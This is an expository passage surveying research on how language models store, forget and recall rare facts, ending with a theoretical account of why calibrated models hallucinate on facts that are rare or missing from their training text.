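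A real model also needs capacity for grammar, reasoning, code and everything else in its training data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory left for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count suggests. If only 1% of the 14 billion bits were available, the model could store about 3 million biographies.

### The cost of low-value text

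Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model on text in which only one-eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, the ones they wanted it to learn. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. With 100 exposures to the useful biographies, the model stored one-twentieth as much of their information as it did when trained without the others.

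More exposures made up for much of the loss. With 300, 600 and 1,000 exposures, capacity was 3, 1.5 and 1.3 times lower, respectively, than in the junk-free model with 100 exposures. But a junk-free model with 1,000 exposures stores twice as much as one with 100, so when both models had 1,000 exposures, the junk reduced capacity by a factor of about 2.6.

Junk text did no harm when it made up the same share of the tokens but repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, so the number of junk tokens wasn't the problem. The model could learn those biographies quickly, after which they produced little loss and therefore weak updates. But a constant stream of new facts keeps producing high loss and strong updates.

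Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the capacity lost to junk data by putting a special token in front of every useful biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" in front of a Wikipedia article. With 100 exposures, the token cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With 300 exposures, the model did as well as one trained without junk did with 100.

Different presentations of the same facts may also compete. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rewording biographies many times did not reduce capacity. But *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) reports that, in a model with 35 million parameters, biographies competed with question-answer pairs about the same people. The model reached nearly 100% accuracy on the question-answer pairs, which were less ambiguous, and did worse on the biographies.

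### Thresholds in mixed data

The minimum frequency reported in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* also means that a small dataset must exceed a certain share of the training text before a model learns much from it. In one experiment, a 70-million-parameter model was trained on 32 billion tokens of web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. Its accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero when they made up 10% to 25% of the tokens, and began to rise steadily only above 30%. For a 410-million-parameter model given four times as many biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a 30% share and reached 80% when biographies made up 40% of the tokens.

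Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the researchers extended the smaller model's training to 512 billion tokens. The model saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. Long gaps between exposures are unlikely to explain this, because the exposures were only about 170 million tokens apart, and in Chang and colleagues' fitted line for a 7-billion-parameter model, complete forgetting takes around 105 billion tokens.

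The paper compares training to packing a knapsack, in which the model first stores whatever reduces its average loss most per bit. Suppose the loss on web text falls with the capacity M used for it:

web loss = C + A ÷ M^α

Here C, A and α are constants. Taking the derivative shows that one more bit of capacity lowers the web loss by αA ÷ M^(α+1). A bit spent on a fact lowers the average loss by f, the share of all predictions that depend on the fact. If web text makes up nearly all of the data, storing the fact is worthwhile when

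f > αA ÷ M^(α+1)

For example, suppose that using one more bit of a small model's capacity for web text lowers its average loss by 2 millionths of a bit, and that one prediction in a million depends on a certain fact. Storing the fact lowers the loss by only 1 millionth of a bit per bit of capacity, so the web text takes priority. In a model ten times as large, with α at 0.283, another bit used for web text lowers the loss by only about 0.1 millionths of a bit, so the fact becomes worth storing.

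The invented biographies all appeared equally often, so they crossed the threshold together and accuracy jumped. Natural facts differ in frequency, so accuracy should rise more smoothly for them.

According to this formula, the threshold frequency is proportional to 1 ÷ M^(α+1). The researchers tested this by dividing 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with different frequencies and finding where each model's accuracy dropped below 80%. The fitted exponent was 1.15, fairly close to the predicted 1.28. At 1.15, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. For real facts, they used Wikipedia page views as a rough substitute for frequency. The threshold again fell as models grew within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, but at a different rate in each.

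The model's capacity was limited but large enough to store the biographies. It didn't learn them because other uses of the same weights reduced the average loss more. If each biography held about as much information as one of Allen-Zhu and Li's, all 320,000 would contain about 15 million bits, while a 70-million-parameter model could store about 140 million. The theory describes the best possible model of a given capacity and leaves out the training process, where a similar threshold could arise if updates for web text kept erasing the biographies.

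### Fewer facts or shorter sentences

The researchers tested two remedies, both of which give each remaining fact more exposures without using more of the training text. One is to discard part of the dataset at random. With a dataset of 1.28 million biographies, keeping a quarter of them raised a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to 24%, which suggests that the model learned almost every biography that was kept. Keeping 56% raised accuracy to 40%, but when 62.5% were kept, each biography was too rare and accuracy fell back to near zero. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) also cites evidence that removing data can improve the use of limited capacity.

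The other remedy keeps all the facts but adds a condensed version of each, such as a line with only a person's name, birth date and occupation. The researchers tried this on biographies of 275,000 real people from Wikipedia, holding the biographies' total share at 10% of the training text. Adding condensed lines equal to 10% of the original biographies' length made each fact appear about twice as often, and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, the facts appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many.

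A developer who discards biographies loses the facts in them. Condensed lines keep some of those facts but omit most of an article's content. Both methods work best when the facts are just below the threshold.

### Why larger models retain rare tasks

Capacity and overwriting are connected, because a model with more room also overwrites less. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, showed this first in a simple network that learned 32 mathematical tasks. Each task required the network to represent several features, and its width limited how many it could represent. In the long run, the network kept the features with the highest utility:

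utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature for the task

Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and needs features with importance 8, 4, 2 and 1. A rare task makes up the other 10% and needs one feature with importance 10. Multiplying importance by frequency gives utilities of 7.2, 3.6, 1.8 and 0.9 for the common features and 1.0 for the rare one. A network with room for three features will keep only common ones, while one with room for four will also keep the rare one.

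In the narrower network, an example of the rare task begins to build a feature for that task, but updates for the common task then replace it. The wider network already represents the important common features, so the common task produces only small errors and weak updates, and the rare feature survives until the next rare example strengthens it.

Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then presented all the missed examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch but forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to build on. Networks of every width had learned less by the end of training when the gaps were longer.

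They then trained five OLMo models, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text and added two invented tasks. One was to learn a hidden ordering of 100 tokens from comparisons between pairs, and the other was modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. The frequency of task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions, and they also solved examples that weren't in the training data.

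With the same total number of comparison examples, adding 100 every 100 batches gave worse results than adding one to every batch. Gaps shorter than 100 batches made almost no difference. Bunching the examples also meant that fewer training steps contained the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spacing. Still, the results show no benefit from longer gaps like the one seen in people.

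For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, Huang and colleagues also measured how closely gradient updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that would improve the task. They used the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the cosine was almost exactly zero and varied by only 0.02 from batch to batch. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 and varied by 0.09. Ordinary text thus moved the smaller model's task neurons erratically, sometimes towards the task and sometimes hardly at all.

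These tasks have rules, so each example helps the model learn all the others. Other examples don't help it learn a person's birthplace, so a single fact like that may be harder to retain than these tasks, even in a large model. The experiments also didn't include models trained as heavily as those now in use, which may have less spare capacity.

### Opposing updates in Pythia

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar measurement to passages that Pythia models had memorized word for word. The study compared recited passages, which appeared more than five times in the training data, with recollected ones, which appeared at most five times. It also included common and rare passages that the models had not memorized. Each group contained 32 passages, and a passage counted as memorized if the model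 could produce its next 32 tokens from the first 32.

For each passage, they split the effect of an update into three parts:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the passage) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Alignment is again a cosine. The update makes the passage more probable when the cosine is positive and less probable when it is negative.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, training on a passage improved prediction of that passage more efficiently if the model memorized it. For most of training, the alignment between a passage and its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for those not memorized. From step 256 until the end of training, updates from other data worked increasingly against the recited passages. For recollected passages, the average alignment with updates from other data was close to zero.

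Recited passages seem to need repetition because training on other text keeps weakening the model's memory of them, especially in its lower layers. Recollected passages rely on directions in the weights that later updates mostly don't change. The interference from other text was weaker in larger models, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' results.

But the recollected group contains only rare passages that the model still had memorized at the end, so it shows why these few lasted, not that rare text is generally safe. On average, updates on other text did not strongly oppose the rare passages that the model failed to memorize either. Their own updates had less effect on them than on the recollected passages, so they may have been lost because the model learned too little from them in the first place.

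Eichin and colleagues also had to approximate the updates. They inserted the passages into simulated training batches at saved checkpoints, because finding every real appearance would have taken too much computation, and they left out the part of the update that carries over from earlier steps. Their results concern exact wording, so they may not hold for facts that appear in many different sentences.

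### Catastrophic interference and human forgetting

When a neural network learns one task after another, training on the new task can destroy its ability to do the old one. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named this catastrophic interference in 1989, and many researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. Marek and colleagues reproduced it in a language model with 2 million parameters, which they trained in turn on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition. With ordinary training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as the model learned the next. The model did not forget any of the earlier tasks when the researchers mixed in examples of them that it had generated itself.

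This resembles retroactive interference in people, and replaying old examples resembles the hippocampus's replay of recent memories. The main difference is that the small language model lost its old tasks almost completely, while Barnes and Underwood's participants still recalled about half of an old list.

The parallel to proactive interference is weaker. A heavily trained network may also learn new material poorly, but limited capacity can cause this even when no particular old answer competes with the new one.

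Pretraining causes less forgetting than learning tasks in sequence because common subjects recur throughout the shuffled data. In effect, each batch replays what the model already knows about subjects like grammar or France. A fact that appears only once in the data does not recur within an epoch, so only related text can reinforce it.

### Competition inside a prompt

Language models can also confuse similar items within a single prompt. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a long list of values for 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "tools", changed each category's value up to 400 times, and then asked for the latest values. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of changes. Models typically erred by giving an earlier value from the right category, and telling them to ignore old values helped very little.

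Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave similar lists to 39 models, the newest from 2025, and asked for either the first or the latest value in a category. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Older values therefore disrupted newer ones more than newer values disrupted older ones. Experiments with people more often find the opposite.

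Interference within a prompt differs from forgetting during training because reading a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The model fails to select the right value from those in the prompt. Chattaraj and Raj compare part of the effect to the way human memories stabilize after learning, but a model with fixed weights has no such process.

Model size doesn't have a consistent effect on this kind of confusion either. It explained about half of the variation between models in recalling the first value, but almost none in recalling the latest. But Wang and Sun tested a different set of models and found that larger ones were better at recalling the latest value. The models in both tests could still read the values, so neither result shows how well a model would retain a birthplace it saw once during pretraining.

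## Facts that are stored but hard to recall

A model that gives the wrong birthplace for Ada Verhoeven may never have learned the right one, or may have lost it during later training. It may also still hold the fact in its weights but fail to produce it for that question. Similarly, people in Tulving and Psotka's experiment could not recall many words until they heard the category names. Recent tests suggest that this happens often in large models, especially with facts about little-known subjects. The exact frequency is harder to measure because a hint strong enough to bring out a stored fact can also help a model guess one it never stored.

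### Separate tests for storage and recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested storage and recall separately on 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money.

They tested whether a model had stored this fact, or "encoded" it in their terms, by showing it the article up to just before "Bobby Paterson" and having it continue. Because chat models don't always continue a text as expected, they also tried the same passage with a question about the bassist at the end. They sampled eight answers to each task without letting the model reason first. They counted a fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right.

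In the recall test, models answered four questions without seeing the passage. The researchers asked for the bassist in two differently worded questions, then reversed the other two by giving Paterson's name and asking for the band. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered each question correctly more than half the time. The researchers tested models both with and without reasoning, the working text that a model can write before its answer.

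They tested 13 models from the Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemma 3 families. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 57% | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 37% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64% | 24% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 1% | 2% |

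The strongest models had encoded nearly every fact, but without reasoning they failed the recall test on more than a quarter of them.

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. The gap was five points for encoding and 21 for recall, and the other leading models showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty with rare facts is now recalling them rather than storing them.

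### How the scoring affects the gap

Some of the difference between the two gaps comes from the scoring. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. Suppose a model passes each task or question independently, 96% of the time for popular facts and 89% of the time for rare ones. It would then know 85% of the popular facts and 63% of the rare ones, but it would appear to have encoded about 99% of both. These numbers are close to the real ones, even though the example assumes that the passage makes no difference.

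In practice, results on the same fact are not fully independent, so the example exaggerates the effect. But GPT-5's results suggest that the four-question standard still matters a great deal. The model passed both direct questions on 83% of the facts it had encoded and both reversed questions on 74%, but all four on only about 65%. In the largest models, most failures involved only one direction, and a user who asks where Verhoeven was born needs only the direct one.

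Percentage-point gaps are also hard to compare when one score is close to 100%. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones, so encoding failures were about eleven times as common for rare facts. Recall failures were only 2.4 times as common. The elevenfold figure is rough because the model failed to encode only about two popular facts, but it suggests that page popularity still matters for storage even in the best models.

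Calderon and colleagues also argue that making models larger mainly improves storage. In the Gemma family, the share of facts that a model had encoded but could not recall even with reasoning stayed around 30% between 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, but the larger models had encoded many more facts. The share of encoded facts that a model could recall without reasoning rose from about 6% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 47% in the largest, so larger models also seem better at recalling what they store.

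### Guesses, inferences and page views

The passages in the encoding test average 116 words, so a model might guess some answers from context. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to remove facts that a reader could work out from the passage, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. Only 36% of the candidate facts passed this check. Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test on just 14% of the facts, so a weak model can guess few of the answers from the passages.

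A stronger model can make better guesses because it knows which names, dates and places tend to go together. With reasoning turned off, it can't write out an inference, but it can still make a quick one internally. The researchers could measure guessing directly by giving models passages about events after their training data was collected. Without such a control, the figures of 95% to 98% are best read as upper estimates of what the models had stored.

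A weak link to the right answer is harder to classify. The passage about Love and Money mentions Glasgow, the year 1985 and three of Paterson's bandmates. If a model needs all these cues to produce his name, it has stored something about him, but perhaps not enough to answer any ordinary question.

Page views are a plausible but indirect measure of how often a model saw a fact. Calderon and colleagues used visits between February 2023 and June 2025, which reflect what people wanted to read then, not what the training text contained. Every fact on a page gets the same count, even if one appears on thousands of other websites and another appears nowhere else. The researchers expect a more direct measure to show a stronger pattern, and random errors in the page-view counts would weaken the pattern they observed. But popular pages may differ in other ways that make their facts easier to recall,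 such as covering subjects the model knows more about, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exposure frequency.

Even the least visited Wikipedia page is also a poor proxy for an obscure web page, because many websites copy Wikipedia and developers often include it in their training data. The results therefore provide little evidence about a fact that appears once on a local-history site.

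*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about long-tail facts for which sources give different accounts. The three strongest models gave no verified answer in only 2.2% to 2.7% of cases, but their answers were often incomplete. Even the best open model with more than a trillion parameters recalled all the documented accounts for only 52% of the questions.

### Reversed questions

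A model that learns "A is B" often can't answer a reversed question, which gives B and asks for A. This is called the reversal curse. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had stored the link in both directions but failed to recall it in reverse.

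Another explanation is that a model given Love and Money as an option can check whether Paterson was its bassist, which uses the link in its original direction, from band to bassist. It could therefore pick the right band even if it has no link from Paterson to the band and could not produce the name unaided.

Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question had no significant effect on overall results in any of 104 comparisons. Nishida and colleagues found that models often change their answer when a question uses a different name for the same person. Both findings can be true, because gains on some facts can cancel losses on others in overall results, and Calderon and colleagues' rewordings did not aim to replace familiar names with unfamiliar ones.

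### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Reasoning helped the models recall facts that take no logical steps to work out, such as the name of a band's bassist. In the models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This supports the encoding test, although facts that are easy for other reasons would also do well on both the test and recall with reasoning. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones.

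With reasoning, the models trained for it gave the right answer more consistently across the eight samples. This suggests that reasoning does more than vary their answers, which would itself make at least one more likely to be right. In the Gemma models, which have no such training, prompting for step-by-step reasoning made correct answers less consistent.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons for the improvement. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think" repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set of questions. Repeating the sentence helped more than including it once, so the model apparently used the extra computation. On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens lowered accuracy.

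Real reasoning worked better than filler, because the model often recalled related facts before answering. The model recovered most of the benefit with reasoning turned off when researchers gave it a short list of these facts, leaving out statements that gave away the answer. Related facts seem to act as cues, like the category names in the human experiment. When the model made up some of these facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

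Reinforcement learning can also teach reasoning models to recall facts better, according to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), which reports that these models don't use their best reasoning for trivia questions by default. Sampling more answers is not always enough to recover a stored fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model knows an answer perfectly by a measure of its internal knowledge, but is very unlikely to generate it even once in many attempts.

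### A memorized biography that can't answer questions

Researchers can know what a model has stored by using invented facts. In an earlier paper in their *Physics of Language Models* series (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100,000 invented people a six-sentence biography, which always covered birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work in that order. They trained a 124-million-parameter model for about 540 passes through the biographies, until it predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99% accuracy.

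They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. It answered only 9.7% correctly. It did best on birth dates, which always came directly after the person's name, but still got only 33% of them right. Larger models and longer training did not solve the problem. Neither did fine-tuning that left most of the original weights unchanged, so forgetting during fine-tuning was not the main cause.

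Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the experiment with different versions of the biographies:

| Biographies per person | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences shuffled each time | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

The number of training steps was the same in every case, so a person with five biographies appeared about as often in total as a person with one, and each of the five versions appeared about a fifth as often as a single biography. This separates the effect of wording from the effect of exposure frequency, which corpus studies can't do.

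To see why variety helped, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the attributes from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifiers could hardly predict the employer until just before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding details, such as the birth date, university and field of study. A question that contains only the person's name doesn't supply those details. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could predict almost every attribute before any of them had appeared in the text.

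A model trained on one biography would pass Calderon and colleagues' encoding test, because the test supplies the text that came before the answer. A fact can therefore count as "encoded" when the model has linked it to a passage but not to the fact's subject.

Varying some people's biographies also made facts about other people easier to recall. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the pretraining data, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. Training on similar facts in many forms seems to teach a model to attach attributes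 to names, even for people whose own biographies never vary.

Questions can also make facts easier to recall if the model trains on them during pretraining. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

The experiments used small models trained on little except biographies, so the figures don't carry over to large models, whose data contains many examples of varied wording and questions. Five versions of each fact had been enough for Allen-Zhu and Li, but Gaber and colleagues cite these experiments as the reason for expanding each invented fact into hundreds of different documents. Their exposure curve therefore describes facts in varied wording, and a fact repeated in one wording might need far more exposures.

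### A test with more natural text

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used text closer to ordinary web pages. They had a language model invent 100 events and write about each one in a structured fact sheet, news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then continued training existing models on a mixture of 5% invented text and 95% web text, and tested the models with four-choice questions.

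Training on the fact sheets improved accuracy least, even though they look like the clearest way to teach facts and the models memorized them almost perfectly. Training on the varied documents improved it most. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's results, but the comparison is confounded because there were far fewer fact sheets than documents. Models trained on the sheets therefore saw fewer distinct examples, each repeated much more often.

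A further result makes it doubtful that the models learned many individual facts. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about two-thirds of the events and asked it about all of them:

| Questions about | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training text | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events left out of it | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The model improved by 13.4 points on events it had read about and 12.9 points on events it had not, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the specific facts, such as learning what kinds of answers fit these invented stories.

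Flaws in the questions account for part of it. The phrase "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, usually without making sense, and the untrained model often chose it. In more than a quarter of the questions that the model got right only after training, it had chosen this phrase before training. *FictionalQA* is therefore only weak evidence that varied wording helps, but stronger evidence that such experiments need questions about facts left out of training.

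### Partly known facts and relearning

If a model stores facts that it can't readily recall, it should relearn those facts faster than it learns facts it has never stored. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested this with the identifiers of medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. Before fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 800 terms, they sampled 50 answers from the model for each term. If at least one was right, they counted the identifier as latent knowledge.

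The model took 2.9 epochs on average to learn identifiers it had latent knowledge of, and 11.4 to learn the others. By the end of 20 epochs, it had learned 98% of the first group and 70% of the second. It learned an identifier faster when more of the original samples for it had been correct. Latent knowledge still predicted faster learning after the researchers accounted for how often the terms and identifiers appeared in biomedical articles.

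In a separate experiment, the model was fine-tuned on 400 terms from another medical vocabulary and tested on terms left out of the training. It then gave the right identifier for 22 of 379 terms that it had previously got wrong. Terms with latent knowledge were far more likely to be corrected. Fine-tuning may have made these stored facts easier to recall without teaching them, although some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

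These results resemble savings in human memory, where people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. However, Ebbinghaus measured savings on lists he had already learned, whereas Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi compared different identifiers, some of which may have been easier to learn from the start. A closer equivalent would be to teach a model an invented fact, continue training until it can no longer recall the fact, and then test whether it relearns that fact in fewer exposures than it needs to learn a new one of the same kind. O'Neill and colleagues found that forgotten facts kept much of their gain in log-probability, which suggests that relearning would take fewer exposures.

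Latent knowledge did not seem to protect facts from being forgotten, but the evidence is very limited. The model initially answered only 43 identifiers in the second vocabulary correctly, and it got 24 of them wrong at some point during fine-tuning. The estimated effect of latent knowledge on the rate of forgetting ranged from an 84% reduction to more than a fourfold increase. Because the model could already answer all 43, nearly all of them would probably have counted as latent knowledge, leaving few others for comparison. Continued training clearly helped, cutting the rate of forgetting by about 90% for identifiers included in the fine-tuning data.

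### What frequency buys

Seeing a fact more often improves both storage and recall, but repetition alone mainly improves storage. After hundreds of passes over a single biography, Allen-Zhu and Li's model could reproduce nearly all of it but answer hardly any questions about it. In natural text, a frequent fact usually also appears in different words and next to different details, which helps a model connect the fact to its subject. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents, probably because of both repetition and variety.

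Large models may already store nearly as many facts from Wikipedia as they can, so additional exposures would help mostly by making those facts easier to recall.

Facts that appear only once or a few times outside Wikipedia may be stored too weakly to recall. Lu and Zhang's small models rarely learned facts with eight or fewer exposures, and a single exposure made a document's tokens only about 2% more probable in OLMo 2 1B. Reasoning or a better question can't recover a birthplace if the model's memory of it is too weak to make it more probable than other towns. So when a model can't recall a fact it saw only once, it's still more likely that the model never stored the fact.

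## Why rare and newly taught facts lead to false answers

A model that never stored Ada Verhoeven's birthplace will often name a town anyway, when the best answer is that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

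Researchers call a model's plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Pretraining makes them likely when a fact is rare in the training text or missing from it. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on new facts can cause more, because the model may start making mistakes about facts it used to know.

### Why a model guesses

People who write "Ada Verhoeven was born in" almost always go on to name a place, because they rarely start that sentence without knowing where she was born. A model trained to predict such text learns to name a place too. If it has no information about Verhoeven, it spreads its probability over many towns.

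If 500 towns are equally likely to be the answer, a model minimizes its expected loss by giving each a probability of 0.2%. But when the model writes an answer, it picks one town and has a 99.8% chance of being wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that good prediction leads to false statements in this way even if the training text contains no errors.

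### The singleton bound

The argument applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Whether 572 is smaller than 120,523 is not an arbitrary fact, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and apply it to pairs it has never seen.

The first step is to estimate how much the training text leaves out. Suppose its statements of people's birthdays are a random sample of everything people write about birthdays. If we removed one statement, that person's birthday would be missing from the remaining text only if the statement was a singleton, meaning the birthday appeared nowhere else. The share of statements that are singletons is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source will give a birthday missing from the text. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate, after Alan Turing and I. J. Good,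 who published it in 1953.

The second step uses calibration. Weather forecasters are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model gives each group of statements about as much probability as the group has in real text. If 20% of new birthday statements concern birthdays missing from the training text, a calibrated model has to put about 20% of its probability on statements about those birthdays. The training text doesn't show which of these statements are true, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

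Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to questions, and to training text that sometimes says "I don't know". In their version, each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ E − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. δ measures miscalibration. For all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1 ÷ E, it compares their total probability under the model with their total probability in the source of the training text.

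Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave these answers too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the loss, and training would normally make that adjustment.

The proof uses the model as a classifier on an equal mix of valid answers and random errors. An answer counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ E. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when it generates answers is at least about twice the classifier's error rate. For birthdays missing from the training text, the classifier can do no better than chance, so it is wrong half the time. Doubling that gives an error rate close to 100% when the model generates those birthdays.

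### An example with birthdays

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

The smaller terms lower this figure slightly. Suppose the text contains 100 million birthday statements, of which 20 million are singletons. Then s is 0.2, the second term is 2 ÷ 364, or 0.005, and the third is 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an error rate of at least 18.0%. With a million statements and the same share of singletons, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls to 7.7%, so the bound is useful only for large amounts of text. A matching result shows that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of 20.1% or less in the larger example.

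In the 20% figure, s is a share of all statements, including repetitions, not a share of people. In the earlier example of a million facts that follow Zipf's law, half of the facts are singletons, but they receive only 3.6% of the mentions, so the bound would be about 3.6%, not 50%. The bound assumes that users ask about each fact in proportion to how often the text mentions it. If they ask more about obscure people, the model will be wrong more often.

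In this theory, the errors occur on facts missing from the training text, not on singletons. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen, even once, and guesses only about the rest. That model would correctly give Verhoeven's birthplace after seeing it on a single web page. The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many other facts the text doesn't contain.

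Collecting more text may not help much. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) argues that, because language is heavy-tailed, a larger corpus always adds new rare items that the model sees only once.

### Assumptions and forgetting

Kalai and Vempala assume that each document states at most one fact, that the training text contains no falsehoods, and that plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones. For the simplest version of their bound, they also assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This last assumption is the most doubtful, since someone with a Dutch surname is more likely to have been born in Deventer than in Lima.

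Kalai and Vempala also point out that the bound gives no reason to expect errors on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. The titles of published papers usually appear on many pages, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

Forgetting is another cause of false answers, but the theory leaves it out. The theory includes how often a fact occurs but not when, so a birthplace stated once at the beginning of a run counts the same as one stated once near the end, and ten exposures close together count the same as ten spread far apart.

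Good-Turing reasoning can give a rough idea of how much forgetting might add to the error rate. Suppose a model keeps only facts it has seen at least nine times, which is roughly what Lu and Zhang found in small models. The chance that a new statement concerns a fact seen eight times or fewer roughly equals the share of training statements whose facts appear nine times or fewer. In the Zipf example, that share is 14%, almost four times the 3.6% from singletons alone. The singleton bound would still hold for such a model, but it would be far below the actual error rate.

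### Base models and deployed models

The bound applies to base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. It shows that a calibrated model makes errors, but developers don't have to release a calibrated model. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". This system makes no false statements, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly and so have a large δ.

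OpenAI found that the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory, in which post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration, although they study the calibration of generated statements, not multiple-choice answers.

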